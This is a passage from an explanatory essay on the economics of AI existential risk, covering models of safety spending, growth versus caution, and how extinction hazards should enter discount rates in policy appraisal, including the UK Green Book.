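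In the simulated example, ρ and growth are both 2 percent a year, and the hazard today is 0.1 percent. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years, then falls as people grow richer and begin to sacrifice consumption for safety. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology jumped ahead ten years today, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A different ρ would change how soon people start paying for safety and how much total risk they face, but faster growth would still reduce that risk. In this model, patience is a reason to spend more on safety but not to slow technology as a whole.

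### When the argument for speed fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if existing technology is dangerous. If only new inventions carried risk, stopping would be safe. γ must also be above 1 for the planner's own choices to make permanent survival possible. If γ is 1 or below, extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never reduces the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster growth can then bring it sooner, because a society that kept growing could soon reach a higher hazard and stay there, while one that stopped at a low level of technology might last a long time.

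Another condition is that protective measures advance along with dangerous technology. In one example from the 2024 version, safety improves only with time, however fast technology grows. The hazard in year t is A × (1 + t)^(−2), and technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. With k = 0.5, total risk is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is 14 percent. With k = 0.8, total risk is 5 and the chance falls below 1 percent. With k at 1 or more, the chance is zero. Laws, treaties and public institutions may well improve with time in this way, and faster AI research would not speed them up.

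New inventions may be dangerous to create as well as to have. If each invention carries the same risk whenever people make it, making it sooner leaves total risk unchanged, while never making it avoids the risk. According to a passage from the 2025 version, quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, faster growth increases this kind of risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, so that running twice as many experiments at once is more than twice as dangerous. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it remains above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

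2PM's conclusion from the paper, that pausing merely prolongs exposure to danger, goes too far. Growth can be slower than it is now without falling to zero, and a temporary pause is different from permanent stagnation. The argument is also about technology as a whole, so delaying one AI system while vaccine research continues need not prolong the danger from engineered diseases, unless that system would have helped to end it.

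In the timing model, speed improves humanity's chance of survival only if the launch risk is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ten-year jump multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011. Suppose it also brings the launch of advanced AI forward by ten years, and that safety research would have reduced the launch risk at a rate of 10 percent a year during that time. The earlier launch is then 2.7 times as risky as the later one would have been. The jump improves the overall chance of survival only if the risk at the later date would have been below about 0.6 percent.

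## Does the case for spending on AI safety depend on future generations?

Spending can also make the launch safer, whatever date a planner chooses. In the paper on safety spending, Jones first asks how much people should spend if they care only about their own lives, then adds future generations to see how much the answer changes.

### The trade-off

In the model, people live through one dangerous period of ten years, during which they spend a share z of their income on safety and consume the rest. At the end of the period, they face a one-off extinction risk p, which falls as their safety spending rises. If they survive, they live out their lives with no further danger or safety spending.

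People should keep raising z until the last dollar is worth as much to them in consumption as in extra chance of survival. Jones rearranges this condition into

z/(1 − z) = η × p × L.

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. L is the present value of a person's remaining life, as a multiple of yearly consumption. If that value is $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, L is about 180. If η is only 0.01 and p is 1 percent, people should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

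A fuller calculation needs a rule for how risk responds to money. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Half of it is beyond the reach of any spending, and a full year's GDP removes half of the rest:

p(z) = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10z)

The exponent 10z is total spending over the decade, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

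### What Jones finds

With γ = 2 and no weight on future people, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then adds one future population as large as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. The best choice rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Most of the inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations. They vary the effectiveness of spending, the risk (0 to 2 percent), the share of that risk that can be removed (0 to 100 percent), the value of life ($5 million to $15 million), and the length of the dangerous period (5 to 20 years).

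| | Only people alive today | Plus one future population |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline spending, share of GDP | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| Mean spending across simulations | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| Simulations with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Counting future people makes some spending worthwhile in more than half of those cases.

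### Where the discount rate enters

Jones multiplies the value of life after the dangerous period by 0.99 for each year of waiting, which is a discount rate (ρ) of about 1 percent. The rate also affects how much the remaining years are worth when that period ends, because they span further decades.

Someone with 40 years left today will have 30 left in ten years' time, so Jones cuts the value of remaining life from 180 years of consumption to 135. For small amounts of spending, the best share is then roughly

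z ≈ 0.005 × 135 × (yearly discount factor)^10 − 0.2.

With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, this gives 41 percent, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. With a factor of 0.97, or 3 percent discounting, it gives 30 percent. The full equation gives 13.6 percent instead of 15.8 percent.

Both figures for the 3 percent discount rate hold the value of remaining life fixed at $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption. That is reasonable if this value comes from what people pay for safety, because their payments already reflect their impatience. If an analyst instead holds the value of each year of life fixed, the higher rate also cuts the value of the remaining 30 years by nearly a quarter. The approximation then falls to 18 percent and the full answer to about 11 percent.

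### A problem with the units

Jones's baseline fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, at Jones's figure of $85,000 in GDP per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures life in single years of consumption, so it counts only a tenth of the cost. Counting the full cost has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The published 15.8 percent is therefore the right answer for a risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. The next table counts the full cost and keeps Jones's other baseline inputs.

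| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best spending, only people alive today | Best spending, plus one future population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4.9% of GDP |
| 2% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 29.5% |

At the 1 percent risk that Jones treats as conservative, the case for spending depends on future generations, but above about 2.4 percent it no longer does. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates has a selfish reason to spend a great deal.

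In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 percent of US GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year. With the full cost counted, people who care only about themselves should spend that much if the risk is above about 2.6 percent.

### Doubts about the inputs

The survey only weakly supports a precise number. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in slides titled *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists overconfidence and question framing among the survey's possible biases. Lashkari also doubts Jones's comparison with Covid-19, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when faced with a 0.3 percent mortality risk. Covid's deaths and costs were concrete, but it is much less clear what AI safety money would buy. Some of Lashkari's points could favour more spending, though. For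 example, people who dislike unknown odds may want to plan for the worst probability they find plausible.

Lashkari and Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, both question whether extinction is only as bad as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier looks at what governments have paid to avoid it. The United States spent roughly $3 billion on asteroid defence, which by Chevalier's estimate reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. At that value, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing on AI safety, even at a 10 percent risk.

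But low spending is poor evidence that people are unconcerned. Chevalier notes that 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, and suggests that people may struggle to judge very small risks. Each country can also leave others to pay for asteroid defence, because deflecting an asteroid protects everybody.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, objects that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI dramatically. If so, the real sacrifice is the AI that people go without. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models another option, in which a laboratory moves computing power from its customers to safety research and keeps its development schedule. In the model, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the chance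 of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. These figures depend on assumed returns to safety research, so although the model shows that safety need not mean delay, it doesn't establish how much people would actually have to give up.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In Jones's baseline, even the first dollar for AI safety isn't worth spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a cheaper set of measures, on which the United States would spend up to $400 billion over a decade to reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect this to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

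That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits ten years later. At a 7 percent discount rate, the benefits are worth $646 billion today. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

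The discount rate matters little here. The package passes a cost-benefit test at any rate up to 12 percent, or up to nearly 10 percent if only living Americans count. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. Most of that increase comes from assuming a cut in risk five times as large. Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 percent multiplies the benefits by only 1.5.

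They budget at most $10 billion of the total for AI safety and governance. At their cautious values, this spending pays for itself if it has at least a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

The answer depends on how much the early spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would reduce it by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. Their higher figure is believable for a neglected field, and they estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk. But the figure is still a judgement, which they defend by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and supposing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

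### What a democracy will pay for

Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on this argument rather than on the value of the far future. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk justifies almost any sacrifice. A government might then pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies. Voters would not keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley think imposing those burdens on them would also be wrong.

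Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis can count future people through what voters would pay, for moral reasons, to protect them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to help humanity survive in the long run, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

They also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce extinction risk almost as much as one devoted to the far future. Both policies would include the best measures, and once those are in place, further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose safer laboratories would halve the chance that an engineered disease escapes, and early detection would halve the chance that an escaped disease destroys humanity. If the risk starts at 1 percent, whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter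 of a point.

### How far should spending go?

The philosopher Toby Ord disputed parts of this in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He argued that a package of measures can pass a cost-benefit test on average even though its later parts fail. Governments that test each part separately would fund the cheap measures and stop, and the main reason to go further would be the benefit to future people.

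Ord adds that the cost-benefit case is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has a fifth as many people and, by his estimate, values each life at about a fifth as much in its official analysis, so the same package would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much there. Even on Shulman and Thornley's more generous assumptions, Britain could not justify paying for it alone. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. Ord agreed that this would help but said such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

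Jones's model, with the full cost counted, supports Ord on how far to reduce the risk. At a 5 percent risk, spending for people alive today removes 1.1 percentage points of risk. Spending that also counts one future population removes nearly 0.9 points more, so the first reduction is not "almost as much" as the second. Returns could diminish faster in reality than in this model, but nobody has shown that they do.

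Thornley's best reply is that appeals to future generations set no limit on how much a government should spend. Discounting would set a limit, but that limit depends heavily on the rate. The table again uses a 5 percent risk and holds the value of living people's remaining lives fixed. Its other assumptions are that the population is constant and that everyone alive when the danger arrives has 30 years left.

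| ρ | Best spending, only people alive today | Best spending, all generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.1% of GDP | 11.8% of GDP |
| 1% | 8.3% | 22.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.3% | 45.4% |

The discount rate ρ hardly affects the budget if only people alive today count, because most of what they stand to lose lies within a few decades. It changes the budget almost fourfold if all generations count. Jones's single extra population is roughly equivalent to counting everyone who will ever live and setting ρ to 1 percent.

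Growiec and Prettner also count an endless future, discounted at 3 percent. They find that even if the risk is near 1 percent, the low end of AI experts' estimates, people should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year forever to avoid it. That result depends heavily on their very low subsistence level. With γ = 1.5, giving up a tenth of consumption lowers welfare in their model by only about 0.025 percent, so almost any reduction in risk justifies the sacrifice.

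At ρ = 0, the formula allows spending up to everything people have. Ord would limit what a government may demand of the present generation, as does the reply to Arrow's savings example. In *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he suggests that the world might eventually spend 1 percent of its output on protecting its future.

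## Should the chance of extinction be counted in the discount rate?

Many economists include the chance of extinction in the discount rate when policy cannot change that chance. This is mathematically sound, but the figures they use often include things other than extinction, and a constant rate assumes that the risk never changes.

### Why a hazard acts like impatience

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari studied how people should plan their spending when they don't know how long they will live. The same reasoning applies to humanity. Let T be the unknown date of extinction and w(t) everyone's welfare in year t if humanity is still alive. Total welfare is then

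∫ exp(−ρt) w(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T.

The planner has to average this over every possible T. Year t adds to the total only if extinction comes later than t, and with a constant hazard h the chance of that is exp(−ht). Expected welfare is therefore

∫ exp(−ht) exp(−ρt) w(t) dt = ∫ exp(−(ρ + h)t) w(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

If no available policy affects survival, only the sum ρ + h affects how a planner ranks policies. A planner with ρ = 0 and a hazard of 1 percent a year ranks them exactly as a planner with ρ = 1 percent who is certain humanity will last forever. The Ramsey rule likewise becomes r = ρ + h + γg, because an investment is worth making only if someone will be there to benefit from it.

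The hazard also affects the risk cutoff for launching AI. In Jones's singularity case with γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, an effective discount rate of 0.55 percent gives a cutoff of 3.1 percent. If AI leaves the background hazard unchanged, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year raises the cutoff to 3.5 percent, and a hazard of 1 percent a year raises it to 6.2 percent. A higher hazard makes humanity less likely to reach the years in which ordinary growth would have caught up with AI, so those years add less to the case for caution.

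In Yaari's analysis of individuals, a person can buy an annuity, which pays survivors extra because the insurer keeps the money of those who die. If the annuity is fairly priced, the extra return exactly offsets the extra discounting, so the risk of death no longer affects how the person spreads spending over time. Humanity can't buy an annuity against its own extinction, so the extinction hazard stays in a social planner's discount rate.

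### Extinction discounting without impatience

The Stern Review sets ρ at 0.1 percent a year to account for the chance of extinction. This rate implies a 9.5 percent chance that humanity ends within a century, since 1 − exp(−0.1) = 0.095.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern give this practice an ethical foundation. They imagine an impartial benefactor who must choose a policy before learning which person they will become. If the benefactor is equally likely to become any of n people, they should choose the policy with the highest average welfare. With endless generations, equal chances are impossible because the chances must add up to one, and infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity.

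Extinction offers a way out. Let σₜ be the chance that generation t ever exists and nₜ the number of people in it. Give the benefactor a chance κσₜ of becoming each member of that generation, where κ is the same for everybody. People in different generations then have equal chances, on the condition that their generation exists. The chances have to add up to one, so

κ × Σ σₜnₜ = 1.

A suitable κ exists only if Σ σₜnₜ, the expected number of people who ever live, is finite. If one exists, the benefactor should maximise the sum of every generation's welfare, weighted by σₜ, the probability that the generation exists. This is discounted utilitarianism with no pure time preference (ρ = 0) and with the extinction hazard included in the discount rate.

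The condition can fail. With 130 million births a year and Stern's hazard, the expected number of future births is 130 billion. If births instead grew by 0.2 percent a year forever, they would grow faster than the chance of survival fell, and the expected number would be infinite. It would also be infinite if humanity had any chance of lasting forever with a steady population. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated example, that chance is about 65 percent. Chichilnisky and her co-authors rule this out by assuming that the chance of survival eventually falls to zero.

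They also need each person's welfare to have upper and lower limits. With γ = 0.5 and 2 percent growth, welfare per person would eventually grow by about 1 percent a year, so a hazard of 0.1 percent would not keep the total finite. Welfare has an upper limit if γ is above 1, and a lower limit if consumption never falls towards zero.

Their most restrictive assumption is that human action has a negligible effect on the hazard. This fits the dangers they list (the slowly brightening sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts) better than it fits climate change, even though they introduce the subject by saying that badly managed climate change could hasten extinction.

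Counting only natural dangers would justify a far lower rate than Stern's. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. The table compares the rate this implies with two rates that governments have used or considered.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of extinction within a century | Value of a constant flow of welfare at ρ = 0, in years of present welfare |
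|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (Ord's estimate for natural risks) | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1% (UK Green Book, if it all meant extinction) | 63% | 100 |

If Ord is roughly right, nearly all of Stern's 0.1 percent must represent dangers that people create, the kind that policy might change.

### What the UK Treasury's 1 percent covers

The Green Book's ρ includes an allowance for catastrophe, labelled L in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which has been 1 percent a year since 2003. Read as an annual risk of extinction, it implies a 63 percent chance that humanity will end within a century, which nobody at the Treasury appears to believe. The figure's history explains why it is so high.

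*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, traces the value of L to four studies. Only one used a perceived risk of the end of mankind. The other three used an individual's chance of dying, which one of them put at 1.18 percent a year. The value of L has stayed the same since 2003, although its official definition has changed. In 2003 it covered major wars, natural disasters and inventions that make a project obsolete. By 2018 it also included a small premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy, and the 2026 wording no longer mentions obsolescence.

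These parts call for different treatment:

| What L might stand for | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Human extinction that policy cannot affect | In the discount rate, or in the probability that each year arrives |
| A disaster that leaves survivors poorer | In the consumption discount rate, usually as a reduction |
| The death of individuals | In the population N(t), which also counts births |
| A project becoming obsolete | In the expected benefits of that project |
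| Benefits that rise and fall with the economy | In a separate risk premium |

Discounting by individual death rates would suit a planner who cares only about people alive today. If the planner counts everyone, it would amount to treating the replacement of one generation by the next as a gradual extinction. The risk of obsolescence differs between projects, so the chance that a computer system will be useless in ten years is no reason to discount the benefits of a flood barrier.

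The standard theory includes a small premium for ordinary economic risk. Freeman and Groom consider a project that should yield £100 million in ten years, with a 95 percent range of £50 million to £150 million. With γ = 1 and the past variation in Britain's consumption growth, the premium is at most 0.22 percentage points.

Freeman and Groom point out that the risk of a disaster with survivors lowers the discount rate, whereas the risk of extinction raises it. Saving is futile if nobody survives, but especially valuable if the survivors will be poor. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that permanently cuts consumption by 30 percent. With γ = 1.25, an extra unit of consumption is worth 0.7^(−1.25), or 1.56, times as much after the disaster as without it. The discount rate on a safe benefit therefore falls by 0.56 percentage points. The same 1 percent annual chance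 of a 90 percent cut would lower the rate by nearly 17 points, while the same chance of extinction would raise it by one point.

So a single allowance for "catastrophe" can easily move the discount rate in the wrong direction. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Freeman and Groom quote, gave our civilisation no better than even odds of reaching the end of the century without a serious setback. Treating this as a forecast of extinction would add about 0.7 percentage points to the rate. But people could survive a serious setback, and preparing for one may call for a lower rate.

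When Freeman and Groom asked economists and officials what L should be, the median answer was 0.7 percent, but respondents seem to have interpreted L differently. One wanted at least 6 percent, arguing that stock investors earn 5 percent for bearing risk before any allowance for catastrophe. Another wanted less than 1 percent to avoid penalising long-term investment.

They advise keeping L at 1 percent but redefining it as a risk premium for the average project. They would separately deduct 0.5 points to account for rare economic disasters. For projects that pay off mainly in bad times, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend a total rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. A benefit of £100 in thirty years is then worth £64 today rather than £41. Their formula has no separate term for extinction. Leaving it out makes little difference to most public projects, since at Stern's hazard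 rate the term would reduce the value of a benefit thirty years away by only 3 percent.

The government has since cut the Green Book's headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

### When the danger falls over time

A hazard need not be constant. If it is h(s) in year s, the chance that humanity survives to year t is

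S(t) = exp(−∫ h(s) ds), with s running from 0 to t.

The discount rate on welfare in year t is then ρ + h(t), so it falls whenever the hazard falls. The next table compares a hazard that stays at 1 percent a year with one that drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent after fifty years, perhaps because humanity gets through a dangerous period and spreads out or becomes better protected. The last column gives the constant yearly rate that would produce the same chance of survival as the falling hazard.

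| Years from now | Chance of survival, hazard always 1% | Chance of survival, hazard falls after 50 years | Equivalent constant rate for the falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 61% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 60% | 0.51% |
| 200 | 14% | 60% | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 55% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 22% | 0.015% |

Both cases carry the same 39 percent risk of extinction in the next 50 years. They differ only in what the survivors can expect after that, which greatly changes the value of the future for a patient planner.

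| ρ | Constant flow of welfare, hazard always 1% | Constant flow of welfare, hazard falls after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 6,105 years |
| 0.1% | 91 years | 563 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 68 years |
| 3% | 25 years | 26 years |

Someone who believes that the coming decades are dangerous therefore cannot add today's hazard to the discount rate permanently, because that assumes the danger will last forever. This mistake reduces the estimated value of the future by a factor of 61 if ρ = 0, but it hardly matters if ρ is 3 percent, because discounting for impatience already gives little weight to most of the years in question.

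Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. Suppose the yearly hazard is constant but equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The expected chance of surviving a century is the average of 37 and 99 percent, or 68 percent, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.39 percent. Over a thousand years the equivalent rate is 0.08 percent. This is Weitzman's averaging argument again, but it is better justified here than for ρ because the hazard is a matter of fact. If humanity survives the next hundred years, that will also be evidence for the lower hazard. The probability of the higher one will have fallen from 50 to 27 percent, and the planner should use a lower rate from then on.

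HM Treasury also lowers its rates over time, but its stated reason is uncertainty about the values in its formula, not a forecast that the world will become safer. Its rate for health and life falls from 1.5 percent to 1.29 percent after 30 years and 1.07 percent after 75, the same proportional fall as in its main rate.

If the discount rate falls because the hazard falls on a known date, the planner has no reason to abandon the plan later. Forty years from now, the planner will still apply 1 percent to the ten remaining dangerous years and 0.01 percent to the years after them, as intended from the start.

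### Count the risk once

An analyst can account for extinction risk that policy cannot affect by adding the hazard to the discount rate. Alternatively, the analyst can leave it out of the rate and weight scenarios in which humanity ends at different dates by their probabilities. Done correctly, both methods give the same answer, but using them together would count the same risk twice.

Counting extinction risk in both the discount rate and the model's survival probabilities multiplies each year's welfare by the chance of survival twice. With no pure time preference (ρ = 0) and a constant annual extinction risk h, this halves the value of a future with constant annual welfare, from 1/h to 1/(2h), whatever the risk is. At Stern's risk of 0.1 percent a year, a future worth 1,000 years of present welfare is valued at 500.

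An analyst who uses a published rate can easily count extinction twice. Suppose the analyst takes the Treasury's 1.5 percent rate for health and life, accepts that 1 percentage point of it (L) stands for extinction, and then adds extinction scenarios with the same hazard. The present value of a constant flow of welfare falls from 67 years' worth to 40. The analyst should first remove L and use the remaining 0.5 percent. If L is instead a premium for economic risk, it should not be in a welfare rate at all, which is why Freeman and Groom call its inclusion in the health rate inconsistent.

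Growiec and Prettner run a similar risk of double-counting, since they count survival separately and their ρ may already partly reflect fear of extinction. A small overlap would matter little at a ρ of 3 percent but could matter a great deal at 0.2 percent, their lowest value. If half of that 0.2 percent stood for extinction, removing the overlap would double the value of a constant future, before accounting for any explicit hazard.

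A one-off risk belongs in the scenarios, because a constant discount rate cannot represent it. Suppose a launch in the near future carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and humanity is safe afterwards. Humanity then has a 90 percent chance of reaching any later year. Spreading the same risk over a century gives a hazard of about 0.105 percent a year, which produces the correct chance of survival only for year 100. The chance of reaching year 10 comes out at 99 percent, which is too high, and the chance of reaching year 1,000 at 35 percent, which is far too low. An analyst of AI policy can leave the risk from asteroids in the discount rate, but should give the launch its own extinction probability, which can then differ between policies.

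## What goes wrong when AI policy itself changes the chance of extinction?

When policy can change the extinction risk, an analyst who includes that risk in a fixed discount rate may miss the whole benefit of a safety policy. Suppose ρ is 1 percent a year, the extinction hazard h is also 1 percent a year, and welfare stays constant for as long as humanity lasts. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present welfare. A policy that permanently halves the hazard raises this to 1/0.015, or 66.7 years. But an analyst who uses the original combined rate of 2 percent both with and without the policy will value both futures at 50 years and record no gain.

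This analyst will reject the policy if it costs anything. Yet halving the hazard would be worth giving up a quarter of everyone's welfare in every future year, since three-quarters of 66.7 is 50. With γ = 2 and a year of life worth six times annual consumption, as in Jones's model, people would lose a quarter of their welfare only if they gave up 60 percent of their consumption.

The same mistake makes risky policies look better than they are. Suppose faster deployment of AI would raise welfare by 10 percent in every year but also raise the annual hazard from 1 to 1.5 percent. At a fixed discount rate of 2 percent, the value of the future appears to rise by 5 years of present welfare, but it actually falls from 50 years to 44 once the discount rate includes the added hazard.

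An analyst who uses a fixed discount rate also undervalues the benefit of AI safety to other long-term projects. A year of welfare a century from now has a weight of 0.135 if the extinction hazard is 1 percent and 0.223 if it is 0.5 percent, because at the lower hazard people are more likely to be alive to enjoy it. A successful AI safety programme would therefore make sea walls and careful storage of nuclear waste more worthwhile.

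The remedy is to use the same ρ for every policy but give each policy its own chance of survival to each year. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) does this with ρ set to zero. It divides the difference between two climate policies into a part due to the change in risk and a part due to the change in consumption. In its model, the preferred policy depends more on the risk of extinction than on ordinary climate damage.

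The same method works equally well for AI. Suppose a safety policy permanently reduces consumption by 10 percent and lowers the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.9 percent a year. With ρ = 1 percent and Jones's values for welfare, the lower risk is worth 2.6 years of present welfare and the lost consumption is worth 0.9 years, so the policy is worth adopting.

### A hazard that depends on what people have done

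Environmental economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) studied disasters that reduce consumption to zero, and treated an irreversible one as cutting short society's planning period. In Cropper's model, disaster strikes when pollution crosses an unknown threshold. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel used an unknown threshold for global warming in 1996.

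Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, instead let the risk depend on how much pollution has built up. If the danger is an unknown threshold, a society that has safely reached some level of pollution can stay there safely, but if it is a continuing hazard, staying there is dangerous every year. Gan draws a similar distinction between creating a stronger AI model and using an existing one.

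Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, work out the continuing-hazard case for a growing economy. Let Q be the stock of greenhouse gas in the air, e the yearly emissions, and f the fraction of the stock that disappears each year. The stock then changes at the rate

Q̇ = e − fQ.

The hazard in year t is h(Q(t)), which takes the place of h(t) in the previous section's formula for the chance of survival.

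A tonne emitted today raises the stock for many years. In each of those years it raises the hazard, which lowers the weight on all the welfare that would have followed. If the disaster is extinction, and both the stock and yearly welfare w are steady, one extra unit of stock costs

h′(Q) × w/[(ρ + h)(ρ + h + f)],

where h′(Q) is the increase in the hazard per unit of stock. The expression w/(ρ + h) is the value of the future that people stand to lose. Dividing by ρ + h + f adds up the extra danger over the years before the unit disappears.

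For AI, the stock might be the number of stolen copies of a dangerous model. Suppose a theft adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly hazard, and ρ and h are both 1 percent. If nobody can ever recover or neutralise the copies, the loss from the theft is 0.25 years of present welfare. If better defences remove a tenth of the extra danger each year, the loss is 0.04 years, or about two weeks. An analyst with a fixed discount rate would put both losses at zero.

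Tsur and Zemel stress that the hazard has two opposing effects on policy. It raises the discount rate, which weakens the case for acting early. But it also gives people a new reason to act, because they can lower the hazard by cutting emissions.

In an unregulated economy, only the first effect operates. One firm's emissions barely change the hazard, so each firm ignores its own effect on it. Emissions rise to the highest profitable level, and the hazard rises with them. A planner would instead tax emissions at a rate that rises as the economy grows, until firms stop emitting and the hazard fades to zero. Growth matters because it gives people ever more to lose, while the extra cost of clean energy has an upper limit. In Tsur and Zemel's earlier model, which had no growth, the best tax reduced emissions but did not end them.

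The explanation of why firms do too little applies to AI. A developer that expects catastrophe whatever it does will discount the future more heavily and see no benefit in slowing down. The conclusion that the dangerous activity should eventually stop is harder to apply. Tsur and Zemel assume that clean energy can replace fossil fuel at a constant price and that growth comes from elsewhere. In Jones's models, the dangerous technology is the source of growth, and nobody knows what a safe substitute would cost. The disaster in Tsur and Zemel's model also leaves survivors, whose consumption drops to a set level and then starts growing again.

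### When danger makes people less careful

In a fishery, the same yearly risk of collapse can lead a manager to catch more fish or fewer. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, derive the rule for the best stock of fish, s, when the whole stock might suddenly die:

G′(s) = r + h(s) + h′(s) G(s)/(r + h(s)).

G(s) is the yearly natural growth of the stock, r is the discount rate on income, and h(s) is the yearly chance of collapse. G′ falls as the stock rises, so anything that increases the right-hand side reduces the best stock. The term h(s) reduces it because fish left in the sea may be lost. The last term raises it if a larger stock is safer, since h′(s) is then negative.

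Suppose r is 5 percent, s is the stock as a share of the most the sea can support, and yearly growth is s(1 − s). With no risk of collapse, the manager should keep the stock at 47.5 percent. With a fixed 7.5 percent yearly risk, the best stock falls to about 44 percent. If the risk is instead 20 percent times (1 − s), the manager can lower it by keeping a larger stock, and should let the stock grow to 62.5 percent, where the risk is again 7.5 percent.

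Being able to reduce the danger justifies greater care only if the reduction is large enough. In this fishery, the manager should keep more fish than in a world with no risk only if raising the stock by ten percentage points cuts the yearly risk by at least about 0.4 points. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) reaches a similar result for pollution. A constant risk of a "doomsday" that ends all economic activity makes more pollution optimal, while a risk that rises with pollution makes less pollution optimal only if it rises steeply enough.

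De Zeeuw and Zemel also consider a disaster that people survive but that makes existing pollution more harmful from then on. This threat is always a reason to pollute less, even if its probability is fixed, because survivors would suffer from whatever pollution was left, while a doomsday would leave nobody to suffer from it. An AI catastrophe that left people alive but badly off could therefore justify precautions that a fixed risk of extinction would not.

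These results also depend on the planner's attitude to risk. *On the Value of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) considers pollution that raises the chance of collapse, and recommends much stricter policy if the planner is averse to risk in total welfare.

### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a greater danger of extinction weakens people's incentive to prevent it. In their model, humanity ends each year with probability h. If it survives, each person dies with probability m, whatever their age, and births add a fraction b to the population. Nobody has any other reason to discount, so ρ is zero.

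The next table gives the weight that different decision-makers put on next year's welfare, relative to this year's. The last two columns show these weights as yearly discount rates for a constant population with a death rate of 1 percent.

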